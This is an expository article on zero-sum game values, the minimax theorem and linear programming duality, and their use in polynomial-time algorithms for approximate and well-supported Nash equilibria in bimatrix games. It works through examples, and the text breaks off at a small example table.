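# The value of a zero-sum game as a threshold: minimax guarantees, regret bounds and approximate equilibria

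## Regret, approximate equilibrium and the minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee however the other plays, and that the other can keep the first from exceeding. John von Neumann proved this in 1928. A computer can find the value and the strategies that attain it by linear programming, which means maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities.

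Most interactions are not zero-sum. Two firms that set prices, for example, have interests that partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard solution for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies at which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding one is much harder than solving a zero-sum game, so computer scientists have looked for fast algorithms that leave each player only a little to gain. Several of these algorithms set one player's payoffs aside, compute the value of the zero-sum game defined by the other player's payoffs, and compare it with a fixed threshold. If the value is low, the opponent has a strategy that limits what that player can earn, so the player has little to gain by deviating. If the value is high, the player has a strategy that already earns a lot, and because payoffs have an upper limit, deviating can add little.

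### Games, strategies and regret

A bimatrix game is a pair (R, C) of matrices of the same shape. The row player chooses a row i and the column player simultaneously chooses a column j. The row player then receives Rᵢⱼ and the column player receives Cᵢⱼ. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, written x for the row player and y for the column player. Its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure strategy puts all its probability on one action. When the players randomise independently, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀRy and the column player's is xᵀCy.

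By convention, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Any game can be rescaled to fit this range, since adding a constant to every entry of a player's matrix changes no comparison between strategies, and multiplying the matrix by a positive number only changes the unit. A gain of 0.1 is then a tenth of the distance between the worst and best payoffs the scale allows. No player can gain more than 1 by switching strategies, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium with error 1, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, and only smaller errors are informative.

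The example throughout is a small game in which two friends want to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers the concert and the column player prefers the football match. Both get a payoff of zero if they spend the evening apart. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column 1 (concert) | Column 2 (match) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (concert) | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
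| Row 2 (match) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1 |

Against a mixed strategy y, row i earns (Ry)ᵢ, the i-th entry of the vector Ry. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of these entries, which cannot exceed the largest one. Some single row is therefore always a best response to y, meaning that no strategy earns more against y, and the player can find it by comparing the entries of Ry. This reduces a claim about infinitely many mixed strategies to a check on finitely many rows.

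Regret is the payoff of a best response minus the payoff the player actually gets. For the row player it is

maxᵢ (Ry)ᵢ − xᵀRy

and for the column player

maxⱼ (xᵀC)ⱼ − xᵀCy.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) at which both regrets are zero. The example has three equilibria. In the first, both friends go to the concert, and in the second, both go to the match. In the third, both randomise, with the row player choosing the concert with probability 2/3 and the column player choosing it with probability 1/3. Each friend then earns 1/3 on average from either choice, so neither has a reason to change.

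### Two kinds of approximate equilibrium

An ε-Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies at which each player's regret is at most ε. Most of the literature focuses on this notion. Its weakness is that regret averages over a player's actions, so a player can put a small probability on a terrible action and still have low regret if the rest of the strategy is good.

The stricter notion rules this out. In an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, every action in a player's support earns within ε of a best response. Czumaj, Deligkas and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Methods for Computing Approximate Equilibria*, express the requirement through what they call pure strategy regret, the best-response payoff minus the payoff of the worst action in the support:

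maxᵢ (Ry)ᵢ − min over i in the support of x of (Ry)ᵢ.

Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, because if each action in the support earns at least the maximum minus ε, then so does any average of them. The converse fails, as the example of the two friends shows. Suppose the column player always goes to the concert, and the row player goes there with probability 0.9 and to the match with probability 0.1. The row player earns 0.9 where 1 was available, a regret of 0.1. The column player earns 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 from the concert and would earn 0.1 from the match, so the column player's regret is zero. The pair is therefore a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. But the row player sometimes chooses the match, which earns 0, 1 below the best response. As a well-supported equilibrium, the pair therefore has error 1, the largest possible.

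At error 0, both notions describe an exact Nash equilibrium, because a player's average shortfall is zero only if every action in the support has zero shortfall.

### The minimax theorem

Now let M be a single matrix of payoffs that the row player receives and the column player pays. In the notation above this is the game (M, −M). Von Neumann's theorem states that

max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy,

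where x and y range over all mixed strategies. The common number is the value of the game.

On the left side, the row player must announce a mixed strategy before the column player replies, and on the right side the order is reversed. By the theorem, going first is no disadvantage as long as only the probabilities become public, and not the action finally drawn. Without randomisation, going first can be a disadvantage. Let M be the row player's matrix from the example, with 1 and 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A row player who must announce a single row gets 0, because the column player goes to the other place. A column player who must announce a single column can hold the row player to 1/2 by naming the match. With mixed strategies and optimal play, the row player's expected payoff is 1/3 whoever goes first.

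One inequality is trivial. For any row strategy x and column strategy y, the least x can earn is no more than what x earns against y, which is no more than the most any row strategy can earn against y. So any amount the row player can guarantee is at most any amount to which the column player can hold the row player, and the left side is at most the right.

The other inequality is the real content of the theorem, and linear programming supplies it. Since a mixture of columns pays an average of what single columns pay, x secures u against every mixed strategy exactly when it earns at least u against every single column. The row player's problem is therefore

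maximise u
subject to Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ u for every column j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i.

This is a linear program: the unknowns are the probabilities xᵢ and the number u, and they enter only through sums with fixed coefficients. A solution x is a maximin strategy. The column player's problem is the mirror image,

minimise w
subject to Σⱼ Mᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ w for every row i, Σⱼ yⱼ = 1, and yⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j,

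and its solution is a minimax strategy. The two programs are duals of each other. Every linear program has such a partner, and the strong duality theorem states that when both programs have feasible solutions, their best objective values are equal. Here both do, since any mixed strategy will serve with u low enough or w high enough. So the largest u equals the smallest w, and the theorem follows. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives the proof in this form.

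Strong duality can look like a black box, but for games the argument inside it is short. It rests on a lemma of Farkas about linear inequalities. Either the system Ay ≤ b has a nonnegative solution y, or there are nonnegative multipliers z with zᵀA ≥ 0 and zᵀb < 0. (Both cannot hold, since then 0 ≤ zᵀAy ≤ zᵀb < 0.) Suppose the column player has no strategy that holds the row player to some number v ≥ 0. Then no nonnegative y satisfies

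(My)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i, and −Σⱼ yⱼ ≤ −1.

A solution with total weight above 1 can be scaled down to a mixed strategy, which only lowers the payoffs. Since there is no solution, the lemma gives a multiplier xᵢ ≥ 0 for each row and a multiplier t ≥ 0 for the last inequality, such that Σᵢ xᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ t for every column j and v·Σᵢ xᵢ < t. The xᵢ cannot all be zero, because then t would be both positive and at most zero. Dividing them by their sum gives a mixed strategy for the row player that earns more than v against every column. So for each v, either the column player can hold the row player to v or the row player can secure more than v. Now suppose the two sides of the theorem differed, and let v be the left side, the most the row player can secure. The column player could not hold the row player to v, so the row player could secure more than v, a contradiction.

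Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem almost twenty years before George Dantzig visited him in October 1947 to explain linear programming. Von Stengel recounts that von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his own theorem. The conjecture took longer to settle than most textbooks suggest, because Dantzig's 1951 derivation of duality from the minimax theorem needs an extra assumption about the game's solution. Complete repairs came only in the last two decades. The derivation of minimax from duality, which is the direction that matters here, was never in doubt.

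### Solving the program

For the two friends, let p be the probability of row 1. The program maximises u subject to p ≥ u and (1 − p)/2 ≥ u, which gives p = 1/3 and u = 1/3. To guarantee the most, the row player goes more often to the match, the less favoured place, because they lose less there if the column player is absent. The textbook chapter *Zero-Sum Games* has a similar case, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the row player wins or loses 2 with paper and 1 with anything else. The maximin strategy plays rock and scissors with probability 2/5 each and paper with probability 1/5, and the value is 0. Adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 4 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. The strategy stays the same and the value becomes 1/2.

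Larger games need a computer, which can solve the linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the input. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) recount in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that Leonid Khachiyan proved this for all linear programs in 1979 with the ellipsoid algorithm, and that Narendra Karmarkar soon followed with a faster interior-point method. The older simplex method usually runs fast, though its standard versions take exponential time on specially built inputs.

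The number of arithmetic steps in Khachiyan's bound grows with the number of digits in the payoffs as well as the number of rows and columns. A polynomial-time algorithm whose step count does not depend on the number of digits is called strongly polynomial, a distinction Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Whether linear programming had such an algorithm was among the best-known open questions in optimisation until OpenAI released one on 24 November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. This changes little for approximate equilibria, because the algorithms for finding them only need zero-sum games to be solvable in polynomial time, which has been known since 1979.

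### A floor without knowledge of the opponent

In a general game (R, C), the row player can ignore C and solve the zero-sum game (R, −R), as if the opponent wanted only to minimize the row player's payoff. Let v_r be the value of this game to the row player, x* a maximin strategy for the row player, and y* a minimax strategy for the column player. The column player can likewise ignore R and solve (−C, C). Let v_c be the value of that game to the column player, ŷ a maximin strategy for the column player, and x̂ a strategy with which the row player holds the column player to at most v_c.

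The opponent in the real game probably does not want to harm the row player, but the guarantee holds either way. The program for x* has one constraint for each column, and together these constraints cover every strategy the column player could use, whether out of malice, self-interest, habit or error. So x* earns at least v_r against all of them. The row player does not need to know C, assume that the opponent is rational, or even know whether the opponent has payoffs.

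The guarantee uses only the left side of the minimax equation. The theorem adds that no strategy guarantees more, since no row gives more than v_r against y*. However, v_r does not predict what the row player will get. Using y* can lower the column player's own payoff under C, so the column player may have no reason to use it. In the example, v_r is 1/3, but the row player gets 1 when the friends meet at the concert.

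The value does bound what can happen at an equilibrium. Let (x, y) be any Nash equilibrium of (R, C). Since the row player's regret is zero, x earns as much against y as any strategy does, and in particular as much as x*. But x* earns at least v_r against everything. Therefore

xᵀRy = maxᵢ (Ry)ᵢ ≥ payoff of x* against y ≥ v_r.

Every exact equilibrium pays the row player at least v_r, and by the same argument it pays the column player at least v_c. At an ε-Nash equilibrium the first step loses at most ε, and the bound becomes

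xᵀRy ≥ maxᵢ (Ry)ᵢ − ε ≥ v_r − ε.

Neither bound can be improved in general. The three equilibria of the example pay the row player 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the last is exactly v_r. For the approximate version, suppose we add a third row that pays both friends 0, which leaves v_r at 1/3. Starting from the random equilibrium, the row player moves a tenth of each old row's probability to the new row. The row player now earns 0.3 but could earn 1/3, so the regret is 1/30. The two columns still pay the column player equally, so the column player has no regret. The pair is therefore a 1/30-Nash equilibrium, and it pays the row player exactly v_r − 1/30.

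The converse does not hold, because a player can earn the guaranteed amount without having small regret. If both friends play safe, the row player uses x*, with probability 1/3 on the concert, and the column player uses ŷ, with probability 2/3 on it. Each earns 1/3, the guaranteed amount. Against ŷ, the row player could have earned 2/3 by going to the concert, and against x*, the column player could have earned 2/3 by going to the match, so both have a regret of 1/3. A lower bound on a player's payoff keeps regret small only if something also limits how much the best response could have earned.

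### Why approximation is needed

In a zero-sum game there is no need to approximate. If x is a maximin strategy and y a minimax strategy, the payoff is exactly the value, neither player can improve on it, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is worth seeing where this breaks down in other games. Add the two players' regrets at a pair (x, y):

maxᵢ (Ry)ᵢ + maxⱼ (xᵀC)ⱼ − xᵀ(R + C)y.

An equilibrium is a pair that makes this sum zero. When C = −R, the last term vanishes and the sum is w − u, the difference between the objectives of the two linear programs. By duality, this difference is zero at their optimal solutions. When R + C is not constant, the last term contains products xᵢyⱼ of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear and duality does not apply.

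There is probably no other fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general bimatrix game either. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, extending to two players a result that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had obtained for four and set out in full in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009). PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere in a finite directed graph must also end somewhere, although the graph may be far too large to search. A problem is complete for the class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all the others, including finding approximate fixed points of continuous functions, for which decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm. Symmetric games, in which the players have interchangeable roles, are no easier, as Jaillet and Farina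 (2026) note in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*. Chen and colleagues also showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete if the permitted error ε shrinks like a fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. The remaining question is how small a constant ε a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. The best guarantee for general bimatrix games is about 0.30954, from Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Under a standard hardness assumption about PPAD, there is some positive constant ε that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee.

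## Solving the two zero-sum games and bounding regret with their values

Zero-sum games give a lower bound on what a player earns and an upper bound on what the best response could earn. Both bounds depend on how the payoffs are written, so the payoff matrices need some preparation.

### Rescaling the payoffs

Suppose the row player receives a bonus cⱼ whenever the column player chooses column j. Against a mixed strategy y, this adds Σⱼ cⱼyⱼ to the payoff of every row. The best-response payoff and the row player's actual payoff change by the same amount, so their difference, which is the row player's regret, does not change. Adding a constant to a column of R therefore leaves regret unchanged, and by the same argument so does adding a constant to a row of C.

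Adding constants to the columns of R can change the value. Let both rows of R be (1, 0). The column player can hold the row player to 0 by choosing column 2, so v_r is 0. Now subtract 1/2 from the first column and add 1/2 to the second. Every entry is now 1/2, so the value is 1/2. In both versions the row player's choice makes no difference, so the row player's regret is zero at every pair of strategies.

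These constants can change the value a lot. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, prove that for any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, some choice of constants raises each player's value to that player's equilibrium payoff, without changing the equilibrium payoffs. Let (x, y) be the equilibrium, U the row player's payoff there, and b a single row that is a best response to y. The construction adds U − R_bj to every entry of column j. Row b then gives U in every column, so the value is at least U. The average addition under y is U minus row b's expected payoff against y, which is zero, so the equilibrium payoff is still U. No equilibrium payoff is below the value, so the value is U. For the two friends, v_r was 1/3. In the equilibrium where both go to the concert, the row player's payoff is 1. The construction adds 0 to the first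 column and 1 to the second, so the rows become (1, 1) and (0, 3/2) and the value becomes 1.

So comparing the value with a fixed threshold means little until some rule fixes the constants added to the columns of R and the rows of C. The bound derived below for the low-value profile holds for any nonnegative payoffs and improves as the value falls. Lowering entries of R cannot raise the value, because a column strategy that holds the row player to at most some amount in the larger matrix also does so in the smaller one. Subtracting each column's minimum gives the smallest entries that column shifts can produce without making any entry negative, and therefore the smallest value. The same holds for the rows of C.

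The procedure is then to replace the matrices by

R′ᵢⱼ = (Rᵢⱼ − minₖ Rₖⱼ) / s_R and C′ᵢⱼ = (Cᵢⱼ − minₖ Cᵢₖ) / s_C,

where s_R and s_C are the largest entries that remain after the subtraction. Dividing by s_R divides every regret of the row player by s_R, so the last step is to multiply the regrets found in the new game by s_R and s_C. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives this rule for ε-Nash equilibria and for the well-supported kind alike. The number s_R is the widest gap between two entries in the same column of R, which makes it the largest regret the row player can have at any pair of strategies. If the original payoffs lay between 0 and 1, it is at most 1, and the multiplication can only improve the guarantee. If s_R is zero, the row player never has any regret, and any row together with the column player's best response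 to it is an exact equilibrium.

Here is a game before rescaling, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Row 2 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3 |

The column minima of R are 0.2 and 0.1, and both row minima of C are 0.3. Subtracting each minimum from its column or row makes the largest entry of each matrix 0.5. Dividing both matrices by 0.5 then gives the running example.

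| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

The row player can be seen as a patrol and the column player as a smuggler, each choosing one of two routes. The patrol wants to choose the same route as the smuggler, while the smuggler wants to avoid the patrol and gains more by getting through on route 2. The row player's value was 0.4 in the original payoffs and is 1/2 in the rescaled ones. Since 1/2 amounts to 0.25 in the original units, the rescaling lowers the regret bound from 0.4 to 0.25.

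*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers every transformation that replaces each payoff by a function of that payoff alone, possibly a different function for each cell. The only ones that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add constants that depend on the opponent's action. Squaring all payoffs, for instance, can change a game's equilibria. Even the permitted transformations need care when there are more than two players. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate bimatrix game against each neighbour in a network, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) points out that rescaling these bimatrix games one at a time would distort how much each counts in a player's total.

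### Games that rescaling turns into zero-sum games

For some games the same adjustments do more than tidy the payoffs, because they produce a zero-sum game, and linear programming then finds an exact equilibrium. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial described this class in 1978 and called its members strategically zero-sum. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, give a fast test for membership. It relies on a quantity from which the added constants drop out. For two rows i and k and two columns j and l, take

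Rᵢⱼ − Rᵢₗ − Rₖⱼ + Rₖₗ.

A constant added to a row or a column cancels in this sum, because it appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So if (R, C) is a rescaled zero-sum game, every such sum in C must be −γ times the corresponding sum in R, for a single positive γ. The test computes γ from one choice of rows and columns, then checks that each entry of C + γR is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column.

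Their example is rock-paper-scissors after rescaling. The row player's payoffs R are (−1, 6, 2), (1, 8, −2) and (−3, 10, 0), and the column player's payoffs C are (9, 13, 5), (−1, 3, 7) and (14, 6, 10). Rows 1 and 2 with columns 1 and 3 give −6 in R and 12 in C, so γ is 2. The rows of C + 2R are (7, 25, 9), (1, 19, 3) and (8, 26, 10). The second row is the first minus 6 and the third is the first plus 1, so the game passes the test. Removing those constants leaves a zero-sum game in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3 at equilibrium, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The test takes time proportional to the number of payoffs, and it averaged 3.6 seconds on a desktop computer for games with 10,000 actions per player. An earlier method based on Moulin and Vial's characterisation took time proportional to the cube of the number of payoffs.

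When γ = 1, the condition requires the two players' payoffs to add up to a row term plus a column term, the case that *Games of fixed rank* treats. That paper also considers games that only come close to satisfying this condition. If every payoff is within η of the corresponding payoff in a game with a known equilibrium, that equilibrium has regret at most 2η in the original game, because the best-response payoff and the actual payoff each differ by at most η between the two games.

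A 2×2 game has only one choice of rows and columns, so it passes whenever the two differences have opposite signs. In the running game they are 2 and −1.4, so γ is 0.7. We can therefore compute its exact equilibrium and compare it with the bounds. In larger games, many such differences must all agree, so a game with arbitrary payoffs will fail.

### Solving for each player separately

For games that fail, the next step is to solve (R, −R) and (−C, C). Goldberg and Pastink (2013) started from this pair of games in *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* because they wanted players who know only their own payoffs to be able to do most of the computation alone. An earlier algorithm by Hartwig Bosse, Jaroslaw Byrka and Evangelos Markakis had solved the single game (R − C, C − R), which requires both payoff matrices.

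In the running game, a row player who chooses row 1 with probability p earns p against column 1 and 1 − p against column 2. The smaller of these payoffs is largest at p = 1/2, so v_r = 1/2 and x* = (1/2, 1/2). The same calculation for the column player, who minimizes the larger of the two rows' payoffs, gives y* = (1/2, 1/2).

For C, let the column player choose column 1 with probability q. This earns 1 − q against row 1 and 0.4q against row 2. Both equal 2/7 at q = 5/7, so v_c = 2/7 and ŷ = (5/7, 2/7). If a row player trying to minimize the column player's payoff chooses row 1 with probability p, the column player earns 0.4(1 − p) from column 1 and p from column 2. These are equal at p = 2/7, so x̂ = (2/7, 5/7). The patrol spends most of its time on route 2, where the smuggler has more to gain.

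| Strategy | Player | Computed from | Guarantee | Running game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x* | row | R | row player earns at least v_r | (1/2, 1/2) |
| y* | column | R | row player earns at most v_r | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x̂ | row | C | column player earns at most v_c | (2/7, 5/7) |
| ŷ | column | C | column player earns at least v_c | (5/7, 2/7) |

Solving two linear programs gives all four strategies, because standard solvers return optimal solutions to both the program and its dual.

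### Regret is at most cap minus floor

Suppose no row earns more than K against the column strategy y, and the row strategy x earns at least F against it. The row player's best response then earns at most K, so the regret is at most K − F. If every row in the support of x earns at least F against y, then each of these rows is within K − F of a best response, so the bound also holds for the stricter notion.

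In the low-value profile (x̂, y*), the column player uses y*, so every row earns at most v_r. Payoffs are nonnegative, so every row earns at least 0 and is within v_r of a best response. Similarly, x̂ holds every column to at most v_c, so every column is within v_c of a best response. The profile is therefore a max(v_r, v_c)-well-supported Nash equilibrium. This argument appears in the work of Goldberg and Pastink and in that of Czumaj and colleagues, and it does not require the two matrices to be related.

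The bound for the running game is 1/2, the larger of 1/2 and 2/7, but both players' true regrets are zero. Both rows earn 1/2 against y*, and both columns earn 2/7 against x̂, so neither player can gain by switching, and the low-value profile is an exact equilibrium. In general, x* earns exactly v_r against y*, and no row earns more than v_r against y*. Since the payoff of x* is an average over the rows it uses, each of those rows must earn exactly v_r, which makes it a best response to y*. The row player therefore has no regret whenever x̂ uses only rows that x* also uses. By the same argument, the column player has no regret whenever y* uses only columns that ŷ also uses. Both conditions hold in the running game because x* uses every row and ŷ uses every column.

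But x̂ comes from C and x* comes from R, and in general they may have no row in common. Let the rows of R be (1/2, 1) and (0, 0), and let the rows of C be (1, 0) and (0, 0). Row 1 guarantees the row player 1/2 and column 1 limits the row player to 1/2, so v_r = 1/2 and y* is column 1. Row 2 minimizes the column player's payoff by giving them 0, so x̂ is row 2 and v_c = 0. At (x̂, y*) the row player gets 0 but could have got 1/2 by playing row 1, so the row player's regret equals the bound v_r. The same holds if 1/2 is replaced by any other number between 0 and 1.

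The example also shows that a profile with low regret can pay both players less than an equilibrium does. The low-value profile pays both players 0, while row 1 with column 1 is an equilibrium that pays them 1/2 and 1. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that every Nash equilibrium pays each player at least as much as a profile of this kind, since such a profile pays each player at most the value and an equilibrium pays at least that. This comparison is between payoffs in the matrices that the algorithm solved, and adding the constants back can reverse it.

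Solving the two zero-sum games takes little computation and often gives a good enough approximate equilibrium. If both values are at most 0.30954, the two linear programs match the guarantee that Li and Li achieve for arbitrary games, and the approximate equilibrium they find is also well-supported. When the values are high, the bound is useless by itself, because a player whose best response earns at most 0.9 and whose current strategy earns at least 0 could still have a regret of 0.9.

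A method can narrow the gap by lowering the cap, raising the floor, or minimizing the gap directly. Jaillet and Farina take the direct approach for symmetric games, using an auxiliary game whose value is the smallest gap achievable when both players use the same strategy.

### Reversing the games to raise the floor

The scale of the payoffs already gives a floor of 0. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2017), in *Zero-Sum Game Techniques for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, obtain a higher one by reversing the signs and solving (−R, R) and (C, −C). In (−R, R) the column player receives the row player's payoff R and tries to maximize it, while the row player tries to minimize it. The row player acts against their own payoff here only to represent the worst case. The solution gives the column player a strategy that guarantees the row player a minimum payoff, whatever the row player does.

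Let u_R be the amount of R that the column player can secure in this game, and y⁺ a strategy that secures it:

u_R = max over y of minᵢ (Ry)ᵢ.

Against y⁺ every row earns at least u_R. No row can earn more than 1, because no payoff exceeds 1. The cap is 1 and the floor is u_R, so every row is within 1 − u_R of a best response. Likewise the row player has a strategy x⁺ against which every column earns at least

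u_C = max over x of minⱼ (xᵀC)ⱼ,

and every column is then within 1 − u_C of a best response. So (x⁺, y⁺) is a well-supported Nash equilibrium with error max(1 − u_R, 1 − u_C), which is the same as 1 − min(u_R, u_C).

The value v_r is the largest payoff the row player can guarantee themselves in R, and u_R is the largest payoff the column player can guarantee the row player. Either can be larger. If the rows of R are (1, 1) and (0, 0), then v_r = 1 because the row player can choose row 1, and u_R = 0 because the column player cannot stop the row player from choosing row 2. If the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 0), then u_R = 1 because the column player can choose column 1, and v_r = 0 because the row player cannot stop the column player from choosing column 2.

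The bound 1 − u_R improves as u_R rises, and raising entries of R never lowers u_R. So instead of subtracting each column's minimum, one should add to each column whatever brings its maximum up to 1. In the example with rows (1/2, 1) and (0, 0), row 2 gives the row player 0 in every column, so u_R is 0 and the bound is 1, which is useless. Adding 1/2 to the first column changes the rows to (1, 1) and (1/2, 0). The column player can now guarantee the row player 1/2 by playing column 1, and the bound on the row player's regret drops to 1/2. Regrets are the same in both versions of the matrix, so an algorithm can keep one copy for each pair of games and use the lower bound.

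In both arguments, the bound on the row player's regret depends only on the column player's strategy. Every row is within v_r of a best response if the column player uses y*, and within 1 − u_R if the column player uses y⁺. Likewise, the bound on the column player's regret depends only on whether the row player uses x̂ or x⁺. The two choices are independent, so each of the four resulting profiles has a regret guarantee.

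The last two columns of the table give the error that each profile guarantees in two games. One is the running game, where u_R = 1/2 and u_C = 2/7. The other is hide-and-seek with ten places, where the row player gets 1 if the players choose different places and the column player gets 1 if they choose the same place. In that game, v_r and u_R are both 9/10, and v_c and u_C are both 1/10.

| Profile | Row player's regret at most | Column player's regret at most | Running game | Hide-and-seek |
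|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x̂, y*) | v_r | v_c | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| (x⁺, y⁺) | 1 − u_R | 1 − u_C | 5/7 | 9/10 |
| (x̂, y⁺) | 1 − u_R | v_c | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| (x⁺, y*) | v_r | 1 − u_C | 5/7 | 9/10 |

All four profiles of hide-and-seek consist of the same two uniform strategies, whose true regrets are zero. The guarantees differ because they come from different arguments for bounding those regrets. The column player seeks among ten places and so cannot earn much against x̂, while the row player hides and earns at least 9/10 against y⁺ from any row. Only the guarantee for the third profile uses both facts.

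Picking the better strategy on each side gives a row regret of at most min(v_r, 1 − u_R). If u_R ≥ v_r, then v_r and 1 − u_R add up to at most 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a 1/2-well-supported equilibrium when u_R ≥ v_r and u_C ≥ v_c. Their proof covers four cases, depending on whether u_R and u_C are each above or below 1/2.

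The condition fails for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), where v_r = 1, u_R = 0 and both bounds are 1. A row player who chooses row 2 has a regret of 1 whatever the column player does. Choosing row 1 would remove this regret, but row 1 is the maximin strategy x*, which none of the four profiles uses. When v_r is high, an algorithm has to use x*, as the threshold test does.

### When the zero-sum games are solved only approximately

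For a large game an exact solution of the linear programs may take too long, or the algorithm may know the payoffs only approximately. Fortunately the guarantees degrade in proportion to the error. Czumaj and colleagues prove this with a lemma about a single zero-sum game (M, −M). Let (x, y) be an ε-Nash equilibrium of it and write v̄ = xᵀMy for the row player's payoff. If the column player switches from y to any other strategy y′, the column player's payoff changes from −v̄ to −xᵀMy′, a gain of v̄ − xᵀMy′. At an ε-Nash equilibrium this gain is at most ε, so

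xᵀMy′ ≥ v̄ − ε for every y′.

The strategy x still guarantees at least its own payoff minus ε against every column strategy. By the same reasoning applied to the row player, y limits every row to a payoff of at most v̄ + ε.

So the true value lies within ε of v̄, and x guarantees at least the true value minus 2ε. A solver can certify this without knowing the true value by computing the payoffs of the best row against y and the worst column against x, since the true value always lies between them.

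For the low-value profile, the error becomes max(v̄_r, v̄_c) + ε instead of max(v_r, v_c). Any argument that relies on x* securing a certain amount must allow for a loss of ε, so Czumaj and colleagues raise their thresholds by ε when they work with approximate solutions. A computed value above t + ε then guarantees that the strategy secures more than t.

Simple procedures can find approximate solutions. *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* (algnotes) gives one that builds a strategy for the column player of (M, −M), with payoffs between 0 and 1, one column at a time. It keeps a running total Pᵢ of what each row i would have earned against the columns chosen so far. In each round it gives row i the weight (1 + ε)^Pᵢ, so rows that have done well count for more, and adds the column with the smallest weighted sum of payoffs. After k rounds, the column player's strategy is to pick one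 of the k chosen columns at random. On the running game's R, with ties going to column 1, the procedure alternates between the two columns and gives y* = (1/2, 1/2) after any even number of rounds.

In a game with m rows and value μ, the strategy produced after 2 ln(m)/(με²) rounds holds the row player to at most (1 + ε)μ. Squaring the number of rows doubles the number of rounds. For a million rows, a value of 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the method takes 5,527 rounds, and the resulting strategy holds the row player to at most 0.55 while using at most 5,527 columns.

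The error in this guarantee is relative to the value, whereas regret is an absolute amount. Setting ε = δ/μ, which must be less than 1, holds the row player to μ + δ after 2μ ln(m)/δ² rounds. The same million-row game with a value of 0.1 needs only 1,106 rounds to come within 0.05 of that value.

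## Combining the two solutions with a threshold test

When a player can secure a high value, an algorithm has to combine the strategy that secures it with best responses. Algorithms based on best responses came before those that solve two zero-sum games, and the simplest needs no linear programming.

### Best responses to an arbitrary row

The earliest polynomial-time guarantee was 3/4, from an algorithm that Spyros Kontogiannis, Panagiota Panagopoulou and Paul Spirakis published in 2006. The algorithm finds the cell with the row player's highest payoff and the cell with the column player's highest payoff. Each player divides the probability equally between their own actions in these two cells. The players land on each cell with probability at least 1/4, so each earns at least a quarter of their highest payoff and has a regret of at most 3/4. *The Search-and-Mix Paradigm in Approximate Nash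 Equilibrium Algorithms* (Deng, Li and Li, 2023) describes this algorithm and its successors.

In the same year Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the guarantee to 1/2 with three steps:

1. Choose any row i.
2. Find a column j that is a best response to row i.
3. Find a row k that is a best response to column j.

The row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player plays j. The row player's best response to j is k, so the row player's regret is

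Rₖⱼ − (Rᵢⱼ + Rₖⱼ)/2 = (Rₖⱼ − Rᵢⱼ)/2 ≤ 1/2.

Column j is a best response to row i. Another column may do better against row k, by at most 1, but the row player chooses row k only half the time, so the column player's regret is also at most 1/2.

No other fixed division of the probability improves this bound. If the row player plays k with probability q and i with probability 1 − q, the row player's regret can be as high as 1 − q and the column player's as high as q. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The row player's bound is so weak because row i was an arbitrary choice and may earn nothing against j, as in this game:

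| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

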